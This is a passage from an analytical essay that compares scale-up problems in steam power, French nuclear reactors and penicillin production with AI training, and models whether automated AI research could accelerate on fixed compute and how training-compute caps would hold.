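The new data also weaken part of Grubler's explanation. He thought the main causes were larger reactors and design changes, including the replacement of American features with French ones in the P'4 series. He estimated that P'4 reactors cost over 20 percent more than P4 reactors, but the audit figures show that they cost slightly less. Grubler also thought safety had little effect on costs, while Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that reactors with fewer unplanned shutdowns had cost more to build.

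They also found that costs fell slightly as EDF built more reactors of the same type, though not as its overall experience grew. This result is fragile. They had data on only 29 pairs of reactors, and size, experience and construction time all rose together, so an ordinary regression showed no significant effect for any of them.

The costs of individual pairs are easier to interpret. The first pair of 1,300-megawatt reactors cost 1,531 euros per kilowatt, 36 percent more than the average for the last 900-megawatt series. The other three pairs of the same type averaged 1,191 euros, 6 percent more than that average. In the N4 series, the second pair cost 23 percent less than the first. Sites differ, and the pattern doesn't hold for the earliest reactors, but it suggests that much of the extra cost of a new size falls on the first pair. EDF then built a few more pairs before moving to another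 design.

France's next reactor, at Flamanville, did far worse. According to *French Lessons* (2025), a report by the American technology think tank ITIF, EDF expected it to take 54 months and cost €3.2 billion. It took 17 years and cost more than €23 billion, and by late 2025 it had still not reached full power. ITIF blames poor choices and worse management, and its first lesson is to design reactors that are easy to build. Cantley and Sahal also write that capabilities are lost when they go unused, and EDF had started no new reactor in France for well over a decade, so many experienced people had probably left.

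The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* argues that as nuclear power grew in the 1970s and 1980s, costs rose dramatically only in the United States. Judging by the audit figures, this claim is fair for France in those years, but even France never got the savings it expected from larger reactors.

### Why a reaction can fail in a larger vessel

Many chemical reactions give off heat throughout the mixture, but in a simple vessel the heat can leave only through the wall. The table compares a round flask with a vessel of ten times the diameter. In both, the reaction is assumed to produce 20 watts per litre, and each square metre of wall is assumed to pass 100 watts for every degree by which the contents are hotter than the cooling water outside.

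| | Flask | Large vessel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 10 cm | 1 m | 10 |
| Volume | 0.52 litres | 524 litres | 1,000 |
| Wall area | 0.031 m² | 3.1 m² | 100 |
| Heat produced | 10.5 watts | 10,500 watts | 1,000 |
| Heat through each square metre of wall | 330 watts | 3,300 watts | 10 |
| Temperature difference needed | 3.3 °C | 33 °C | 10 |

In practice the large vessel does worse than the last row suggests, because most reactions speed up as they get hotter. If this reaction doubles its rate with every 10 degrees, the flask settles at about 4.5 degrees above the cooling water. In the large vessel, the reaction produces heat faster than the wall can remove it at every temperature, so the mixture keeps getting hotter until the ingredients run out or the vessel bursts.

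Chemical engineers respond by changing the design, as Sahal's theory predicts. They put cooling coils inside the vessel, pump the mixture through an external cooler, or add one ingredient slowly so that the heat comes out over several hours.

Stirring causes a similar problem. If engineers use the same stirring power per litre in a tank with ten times the diameter, blending takes about 4.6 times as long. To blend just as fast, they would need 100 times the power per litre, which could wreck the machinery or damage living cells. A small vessel therefore cannot reproduce every condition in a large one at once.

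A pilot plant is a mid-sized working plant that engineers build to find such problems before paying for the full-sized one. They use it to measure heat and mixing in realistic equipment, and run it long enough for corrosion or a build-up of impurities to appear. Developers of AI models use mid-sized training runs for a similar purpose. Moonshot, for example, found its problem with attention scores in a 53-billion-parameter model before it trained Kimi K2. Results from a pilot plant can still mislead engineers if the full-sized plant behaves differently.

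### The six-tenths rule

Companies accept these difficulties because larger plants cost less per unit of capacity. By a common rule of thumb, the cost of equipment rises with capacity to the power of 0.6. Doubling capacity then raises the cost by 52 percent, and increasing capacity tenfold raises it to about four times the original, which cuts the cost per unit by 60 percent. Gordon notes that engineers relate the rule to geometry. A tank's capacity depends on its volume and its cost depends largely on the metal in its surface, which would give an exponent of about 0.67.

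Pressurised vessels do not get this saving on metal, because their walls have to thicken in proportion to their diameter, so the amount of metal rises as fast as the volume. Transport also limits the size of equipment. Manufacturers could not move turbine rotors of more than about 160 tons from the factory to the site, and assembling equipment on site is harder and less precise.

The rule explains why utilities kept buying large steam units despite their faults. A 600-megawatt unit should cost about half as much per megawatt as a 100-megawatt unit. After adjusting for the time each was available, it would still cost about 40 percent less, although this leaves out extra maintenance and longer construction. The rule fails for French reactors. Moving from 900 to 1,300 megawatts should have cut the cost per kilowatt by 14 percent, but the first 1,300-megawatt series cost about 14 percent more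 than the series before it.

### Penicillin

The best-known chemical scale-up of the Second World War was that of penicillin, which a mould produces as it grows. At Oxford, Howard Florey's team grew the mould on the surface of shallow liquid in bottles, trays and bedpans. In 1941 their first patient, a policeman with a severe infection, began to recover but died after the penicillin ran out.

Manufacturers could make more penicillin by filling more bottles, which took no redesign but a great deal of labour, or by growing the mould throughout a deep tank. The mould needs oxygen, and so little dissolves in water that a dense culture can use it up within minutes. In a shallow bottle, oxygen enters from the air above. A 28,000-litre tank has far too little surface for that; the same liquid would cover 1,400 square metres if spread two centimetres deep. Engineers had to blow sterile air through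 the tank and stir it constantly, while controlling foam and removing heat. They also had to keep out bacteria, because some kinds destroy penicillin and could ruin a whole tank.

Fleming's original mould produced little penicillin when submerged, so researchers at a US government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, looked for strains that produced more. One of the best came from a mouldy melon bought in a local market. They also found that corn steep liquor, a by-product of making starch, greatly increased the yield.

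In March 1944 the chemical company Pfizer opened a penicillin factory in Brooklyn with 14 tanks of about 28,000 litres each. Pfizer already made other chemicals by fermentation, which gave it a head start. American penicillin production rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to about 1,700 billion in 1944 and 6,800 billion in 1945, a roughly 320-fold increase in two years.

Nobody can divide that increase neatly between larger equipment and better methods. The new strains were valuable largely because they grew well in deep tanks, and the tanks would have been a poor investment with the old strain. Manufacturers soon reused much of the work to make streptomycin and other antibiotics in deep tanks.

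### Comparing the cases

The questions already asked about chips and supercomputers have less certain answers here.

| Question | Steam power | French nuclear power | Chemical plants and penicillin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did adaptation recur? | Yes, as temperature, pressure and size increased | Yes, with each new series | Yes, often at both the pilot plant and the full plant |
| Did it accumulate? | Partly. Alloys carried over, and faults became rarer once units stopped growing | Somewhat within a series, much less between them | Mostly. Deep-tank methods carried over to other antibiotics |
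| Did effort per step rise? | Research effort unknown, but construction took longer | Research effort unknown, but construction time doubled | Unknown |
| What limited it? | Materials, reliability, the theoretical limit on efficiency and probably demand | Complexity and frequent changes of design | Removing heat, mixing, supplying oxygen and keeping out bacteria |

No one has counted the researchers behind each step in these industries, as Bloom and colleagues did for chips, so none of the cases gives a value for r. Costs and construction times are poor substitutes for those counts because both can rise through bad management even if the research gets no harder, and costs also include concrete, wages and interest.

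We also chose these cases because they are well documented, which makes them unrepresentative. American regulators required detailed records from utilities, France's nuclear costs became a political issue, and penicillin was a wartime priority that received unusual amounts of money and cooperation. A company that abandons a process after a disappointing pilot plant seldom publishes the details, so adaptation has probably failed more often than these examples suggest. On the other hand, historians have little reason to study a plant that doubled in size without trouble. These two biases work in opposite directions, and we don't know which is larger. The cases are therefore good evidence of how growth in size can break a design, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

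## How growth in scale changes cumulative progress

Power equipment became more reliable once generating units stopped growing. A halt to growth in training compute might help AI researchers in the same way, or it might take away gains that growth was producing. Simple algebra shows how large each effect could be.

### A simple model

The model in this section is an illustration made for this comparison, and nobody has fitted it to data. Let measured efficiency be

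A = Q × C^k

The parameter k describes how the value of past research findings changes as frontier training compute grows. If k is positive, existing methods gain value as models grow, as the Transformer has relative to the LSTM. At k = 0.3, ten times the compute doubles measured efficiency without any new research. If k is negative, existing methods lose value, as some optimizers and data filters seem to. At k = −0.15, ten times the compute reduces measured efficiency by 29 percent.

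If Q rises with research effort in the usual way, then

growth in A = r × growth in effort + k × growth in C

with growth counted in doublings a year. Suppose that efficiency triples each year (1.58 doublings), compute quadruples (2 doublings) and effort doubles (1 doubling). Then r is 1.58 − 2k.

| k | r | Yearly growth in efficiency if compute stops growing and effort still doubles |
|---|---|---|
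| 0 | 1.58 | 3-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 2-fold |
| −0.15 | 1.88 | 3.7-fold |

An analyst who ignores scale would get 1.58 in every row. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain over the LSTM rises from about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP to 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which implies a k of about 0.36. With a dense Transformer as the baseline, k would be much closer to zero, but measured growth in A would also be lower. The estimate of r is therefore about the same with either baseline, provided the analyst uses the same one for k and for growth in A.

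The equation assumes that improvements get harder to find as Q rises. They might instead get harder as A rises, perhaps because a very efficient method leaves less waste to remove, whatever made it efficient. Growth in compute would then make further improvements harder to find, which in the long run would cancel the direct benefit of that growth. Steady growth in A would equal r × growth in effort for any k, so 1.58 would be the right estimate after all. With k = 0.3, if compute stopped growing, efficiency growth would drop immediately from threefold to twofold a year and then gradually recover. The version with Q seems more natural for the Transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grows with scale without using up any ideas.

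### Adding adaptation work

Let s be the share of effort that goes into adaptation, so that 1 − s goes into better methods. A constant share delays progress but does not bias r. If s is always one half, the field stays one doubling of effort behind a field with no adaptation work, which is one year if effort doubles annually.

Suppose instead that adaptation grew from half of all effort to three-quarters over four years. Effort on better methods would then grow by 0.75 doublings a year instead of 1, and the true r would be a third higher than the estimate, at 2.11 for k = 0 and 1.31 for k = 0.3. For k = 0.3, this increase would offset about half of the reduction from correcting for scale.

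To cancel a k of 0.3 completely, the share of effort left for better methods would have to fall by 23 percent a year, from 50 percent to about 17 percent in four years. If that decline continued, almost nobody would soon be looking for better methods. A positive k, in contrast, can inflate measured progress for as long as compute keeps growing.

When growth in scale stops, the staff who had been adapting methods to new scales can work on better methods instead, but this gain happens only once. Suppose s is one half and k is 0.3. When compute stops growing, effort on better methods immediately doubles, but the field loses the 0.6 doublings of efficiency a year that growth in compute had supplied. Efficiency would run slightly ahead of its old path for about eleven months, then fall behind, and would be about a quarter below that path after two years. If k were 0, efficiency would stay ahead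 permanently and approach three times its level on the old path.

These comparisons leave out the direct loss from compute no longer growing. If a developer's software improves threefold each year while its compute grows fourfold, the combined gain is equivalent to having 12 times as much compute each year. If compute stopped growing, only the software gain would remain.

### Automated research on a fixed stock of chips

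Eth and Davidson argue that if AI systems could do all AI research, software progress might keep accelerating even without more chips. They assume that the systems could replace human staff in every part of the work and that a laboratory could run far more of them than it has researchers. The model does not test those assumptions.

It does matter for the next premise, that r is above 1. With compute fixed, C^k is constant, so k matters only because it affects the r that an analyst infers from the past. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. At r = 1.58, each doubling takes 77 percent as long as the one before, and if r never fell, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into about four and a half months. At r = 0.98, each doubling takes about 1 percent longer than the last, so progress continues at nearly the same pace.

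Eth and Davidson lower their range for r from 1–4 to about 0.5–2 when hardware is fixed, which partly allows for this. In the model, a k of 0.3 lowers r by 38 percent, which would account for most of that reduction. The reduction also has to cover the effect of experiment compute no longer growing, so it may be too small.

Faster software progress would outweigh this correction. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho now guesses, r would be 2.7 at k = 0.3 and would fall below 1 only if k exceeded 1.16.

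An acceleration also requires new experiments. Better software reduces the compute they need, and Eth and Davidson note that if researchers could train a system the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could test ideas at that size. AI researchers could also design tests more carefully, stop them earlier, or work on prompting and other methods that need little compute. But as the best systems grow, tests may have to grow too in order to stay useful. If the best system were a "GPT-12", researchers might learn little about it from tests on something like GPT-3.

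Training time could also slow an acceleration, since the largest models take months to train. A developer can use some of its efficiency gain to shorten runs. In Eth and Davidson's example, a developer with a 30-fold gain could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. They conclude that training time would probably delay an acceleration rather than prevent it, although gains used for speed can't also be used to improve capability.

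Finally, r has to stay above 1 for long enough to matter, which requires software to be far from its limits. As evidence that it is, Eth and Davidson point to the human brain, which they roughly estimate performs about 10^24 operations over 30 years, a five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4's training. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, and the comparison can't show whether ordinary chips could learn as efficiently or how hard it would be to discover a way to make them do so.

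They put the probability of an accelerating feedback loop at 30 to 60 percent if hardware stayed fixed and people did not intervene. They calculate that even if r were only 0.7, a first doubling in one month would lead to a roughly 30-fold gain within a year. Halting hardware growth at that point would therefore not stop progress quickly.

### Would a fixed scale help or hurt?

A fixed scale would save the time staff spend adapting methods to new scales. Researchers could also reuse settings tuned for one model on the next, and engineers could fix rare faults once instead of meeting new ones at each increase in scale. As software improved, full-sized tests of any given capability would become cheaper.

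If compute stayed fixed for long, researchers might also change what they look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the field developed methods suited to large models because compute was growing. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that would need far more compute than they expected to have, and they couldn't have tested them. With fixed compute, they would have more reason to improve small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If the suggestion is right, a positive k in the historical record partly reflects what researchers chose to look for, and progress after compute stops growing could be faster than the record implies.

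Anson Ho makes the opposing case in Epoch AI's newsletter. Existing models of automated research include labour, and sometimes experiment compute, as sources of software progress, but they leave out growth in training compute. They may therefore attribute gains from larger training runs to researchers. Developers could in principle avoid relying on larger runs by finding improvements that help greatly at the existing scale. Ho thinks such improvements are probably hard to find, because otherwise somebody would have found them already.

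That inference is weaker if Cunningham and colleagues are right that researchers had little incentive to look. Ho also accepts that his argument may not apply to better data, which might keep improving models even if compute stays fixed. He considers a software explosion less likely than he did before studying the question, but still sees about a 15 percent chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

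Forethought's note on scale-dependent algorithms estimates that efficiency grew 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as compute rose, but would have grown only 155-fold with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Those totals imply that efficiency doubled every 7 months with growing compute, and would have doubled every 13 months if compute had stayed fixed.

The figures come from the 2025 version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, which gave a higher total gain than the 3,360-fold they later estimated for 2023. With the later total and a gain of roughly 100- to 160-fold at 10^18 FLOP, about 60 percent of the doublings would remain at fixed compute, instead of half. Growth in scale would then have supplied a somewhat smaller but still large part of the progress.

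Even a 13-month doubling time may be too optimistic as a forecast, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. In the later version, the other improvements that do not depend on scale give a combined factor of about 2.6, or one doubling about every six years. This excludes better data, so it underestimates total software progress.

Forethought argues that scale-dependence could also raise estimates of future progress. If each level of compute makes a new set of improvements worth finding, the number found at past levels is a poor guide to the number available at later ones. Automated researchers who started with 10^32 FLOP might find many methods that nobody could have discovered at 10^27. But this is a reason to expect faster progress only if compute grows first. The evidence for a slowdown is thin, but unlike this argument, it comes from experiments.

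### Can labour replace experiments?

Holding hardware fixed limits experiments as well as training runs. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far researchers can make up for scarce experiment compute. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering headcount, wages, compute and the price of compute.

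One study estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a firm that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to staff by σ percent. Extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute without limit if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, fixed compute eventually caps the pace of research, however many researchers there are.

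The conditions for a feedback loop depend on σ. If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in research has to exceed 1, which is harder to satisfy. If σ is below 1, improvements would have to get easier to find as software improved. If they did, even a fixed number of human researchers would make accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

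One estimate of σ measures the compute input in raw operations. The other divides research compute by the size of a frontier training run, so it counts near-frontier experiments.

| Data | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All, with compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

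The model does not allow a negative σ, but the main estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without running more experiments would achieve nothing.

An example with made-up numbers shows why the two methods give different answers. Suppose the price of compute halves, wages stay the same and frontier runs grow tenfold. A test at a hundredth of frontier scale now costs five times as much. Suppose also that firms shift their spending from staff to compute, as real firms did. Measured per operation, compute became cheaper and firms bought much more of it, which suggests that it can replace labour. But near-frontier tests became more expensive and firms still spent more on them, as they would if they couldn't manage without them.

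Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. It also puts the same estimate of training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the regression's very close fit (an R² of 0.98) is not much evidence for it.

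The raw-compute result is also uncertain. In the last row it falls to 0.89, across the threshold but about one standard error from it. With only four firms and many guessed wages, the data can't settle the question. The study is more useful for showing that the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the frontier.

If a test at a thousandth of frontier scale is always informative enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many tests as it could at full scale. But that number does not grow if the compute for research and the compute for each frontier run grow at the same rate. Small tests would raise the ceiling only if researchers learned to extrapolate from ever smaller fractions of a full run.

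Ryan Greenblatt suggested an intermediate value in the discussion of a post by Greenblatt and Mallen. He estimated, from guesses and informal polls, that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly once they had adapted. With σ equal to 1, that corresponds to a weight of 0.4 for compute and 0.6 for labour. He also estimated that effective labour grows 1.6-fold a year, hardware fourfold and software efficiency three- to fourfold.

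With those weights, research effort grew about 2.3-fold a year, so r is between 1.3 and 1.7 for labour and compute together, but between 0.8 and 1.0 for labour alone. Greenblatt also guessed that doubling training efficiency slightly more than doubles the work that AI researchers can do, which raises the labour-only range to about 0.9–1.1. He gave roughly even odds that software progress could accelerate on fixed compute. His calculation does not include scale-dependent gains. Setting k to 0.3 would lower r for labour alone to between 0.5 and 0.7, because growth in compute would then have contributed to progress in two ways, by allowing more experiments and by making old methods more valuable.

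### Davidson's reply on compute bottlenecks

Before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates, Epoch researchers had used a σ of 0.7, taken from American manufacturing, to argue that fixed compute would soon stop an acceleration. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He first worked out what different values of σ would imply if labour and compute had equal weight and the supply of AI researchers became unlimited.

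| σ | Fastest possible progress on fixed compute, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Davidson considers a limit below 10 implausible, based on what AI researchers have told him they could do with abundant labour. They could optimise every part of the system and choose experiments more carefully, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. He expects σ to lie between about 0.83 and 1, in which case compute would have little effect on an acceleration until labour had grown by about five orders of magnitude. On this scale, even the σ of 0.89 in Whitfill and Wu's last row would allow progress about 300 times as fast, whereas a σ near zero would allow no speed-up.

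Davidson also objects to extrapolating from economists' estimates of σ, which usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two. Automated research could change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them more capable or faster. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if all their colleagues were as good as the best one. And a laboratory needs only one productive approach that uses little compute, whether small tests, better data or tools built around existing models.

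In reply to the argument about near-frontier experiments, Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of these experiments the world could run has therefore fallen over the past ten years, yet software progress did not slow down. This is a good objection to the claim that near-frontier experiments are indispensable, but it is weaker if k is positive. In that case, the growth in training runs would also have raised measured efficiency, which could have hidden a slowdown in researchers' discoveries. The number of researchers also rose over the same period.

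Davidson defines a software explosion as an increase of at least five orders of magnitude in effective compute within a year, without new hardware. He gives it a 10 to 40 percent chance. This estimate depends on his judgement of σ as much as his judgement of r, and he describes his note as rough.

### From better models back to research

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose a σ by asking how much more research gets done when models improve. On fixed inputs, progress accelerates if

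r × (research gain per point of capability) × (points gained from better software) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that it rises 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. With r = 1, their threshold is 1/6.5, or about 15 percent more research per point. They estimate the actual gain at 9 percent per point, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said its models made them about four times as productive. The index has risen 16 points since early 2025, and a 9 percent gain per point, compounded over 16 points, gives a fourfold increase. They think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to keep rising.

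The figure of 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, and it applies to software only if better software and more compute are interchangeable. The authors warn that they are not interchangeable when progress depends on scale. In the illustrative model with k = 0.3, extra compute contributes 1.3 times as much as an equal gain from research, so the figure for research would be 5 instead of 6.5. With compute growing fourfold a year, r would also fall from 1 to 0.62. The required gain would then be about 32 percent a point, more than three times their estimate of the actual gain.

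If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the correction for scale raises the requirement from about 7 percent to 12 percent. The 9 percent estimate lies between the two, so whether progress sustains itself could depend on k, even within the range of current evidence.

In their extreme example, where capability is min(A, T) × T, capability would stop at T² if training compute T stopped growing, however much research AI systems did. Nobody claims that real progress depends this much on scale. That much dependence would correspond to a k of 1 in the illustrative model, about three times the value that Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest.

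There is also a little direct evidence of what AI systems can do at a fixed scale. METR, which measures AI capabilities, had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour declined much more slowly, with each 1 percent gain in speed costing an estimated $2,500. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and newer systems might keep making progress for longer. Still, if AI agents typically level off this early, more AI researchers would add less to progress than an r estimated from human work implies.

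Newer theory does not yet combine these constraints. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour, but explicitly leaves out both training-compute and experiment-compute limits.

### Limits on training compute

A legal limit on the size of training runs would deliberately hold C fixed. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP. Its drafters also want to restrict research, because they expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, five years of research would let a developer reach capabilities under the cap that now take 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about half the compute used for Grok 4.

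If much of that threefold rate came from growth in scale, the cap would stay effective for longer. In the illustrative model with k = 0.3 and effort still doubling yearly, efficiency at the cap would grow 30-fold in five years instead of 243-fold. Today's methods also gain from scale when k is positive, so matching the result with them would take only about 14 times the cap, or 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Forethought therefore sees less need to restrict research under a hard cap. With k = −0.15, however, the same cap would lose its effect faster than its drafters expect.

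A cap could be especially effective against some newer training methods. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers probably works better at larger scale, because a small model that almost never succeeds gives the training process little to reinforce, but it acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence for this.

A cap on the size of each run would still let total compute grow. If the largest legal run stays at 10^24 FLOP while a laboratory's stock of chips grows tenfold, the laboratory can do ten times as many full-sized experiments. The bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate would then loosen every year, even if experiments have to be as large as frontier runs. Developers would also have a strong incentive to improve small runs, as Cunningham and colleagues describe, and staff who had been adapting code to larger clusters could help find those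 improvements. Estimates of k from a period of growing compute would therefore tend to overstate how well a cap on run size holds. A limit on total compute would also keep experiments scarce, but it would be much more intrusive.

The opposite policy, letting compute grow while slowing research, looks less promising if k is positive. Forethought's example is the *AI 2040* proposal, under which training runs would grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while algorithmic progress slowed. At k = 0.3, those six tenfold steps would raise the measured efficiency of existing methods about 63-fold with no new research. New scale-dependent methods would also be easier to notice. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by perhaps a hundredfold, and somebody would soon discover the architecture.

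Automated research would strain either kind of limit more, because effort could far more than double each year. Eth and Davidson warn that rules based on computing power could quickly become outdated for the leading developers. They recommend that governments also monitor companies' research progress and test the most capable systems that companies use internally, since those systems might show a large gain in efficiency before any training run crossed a legal threshold.
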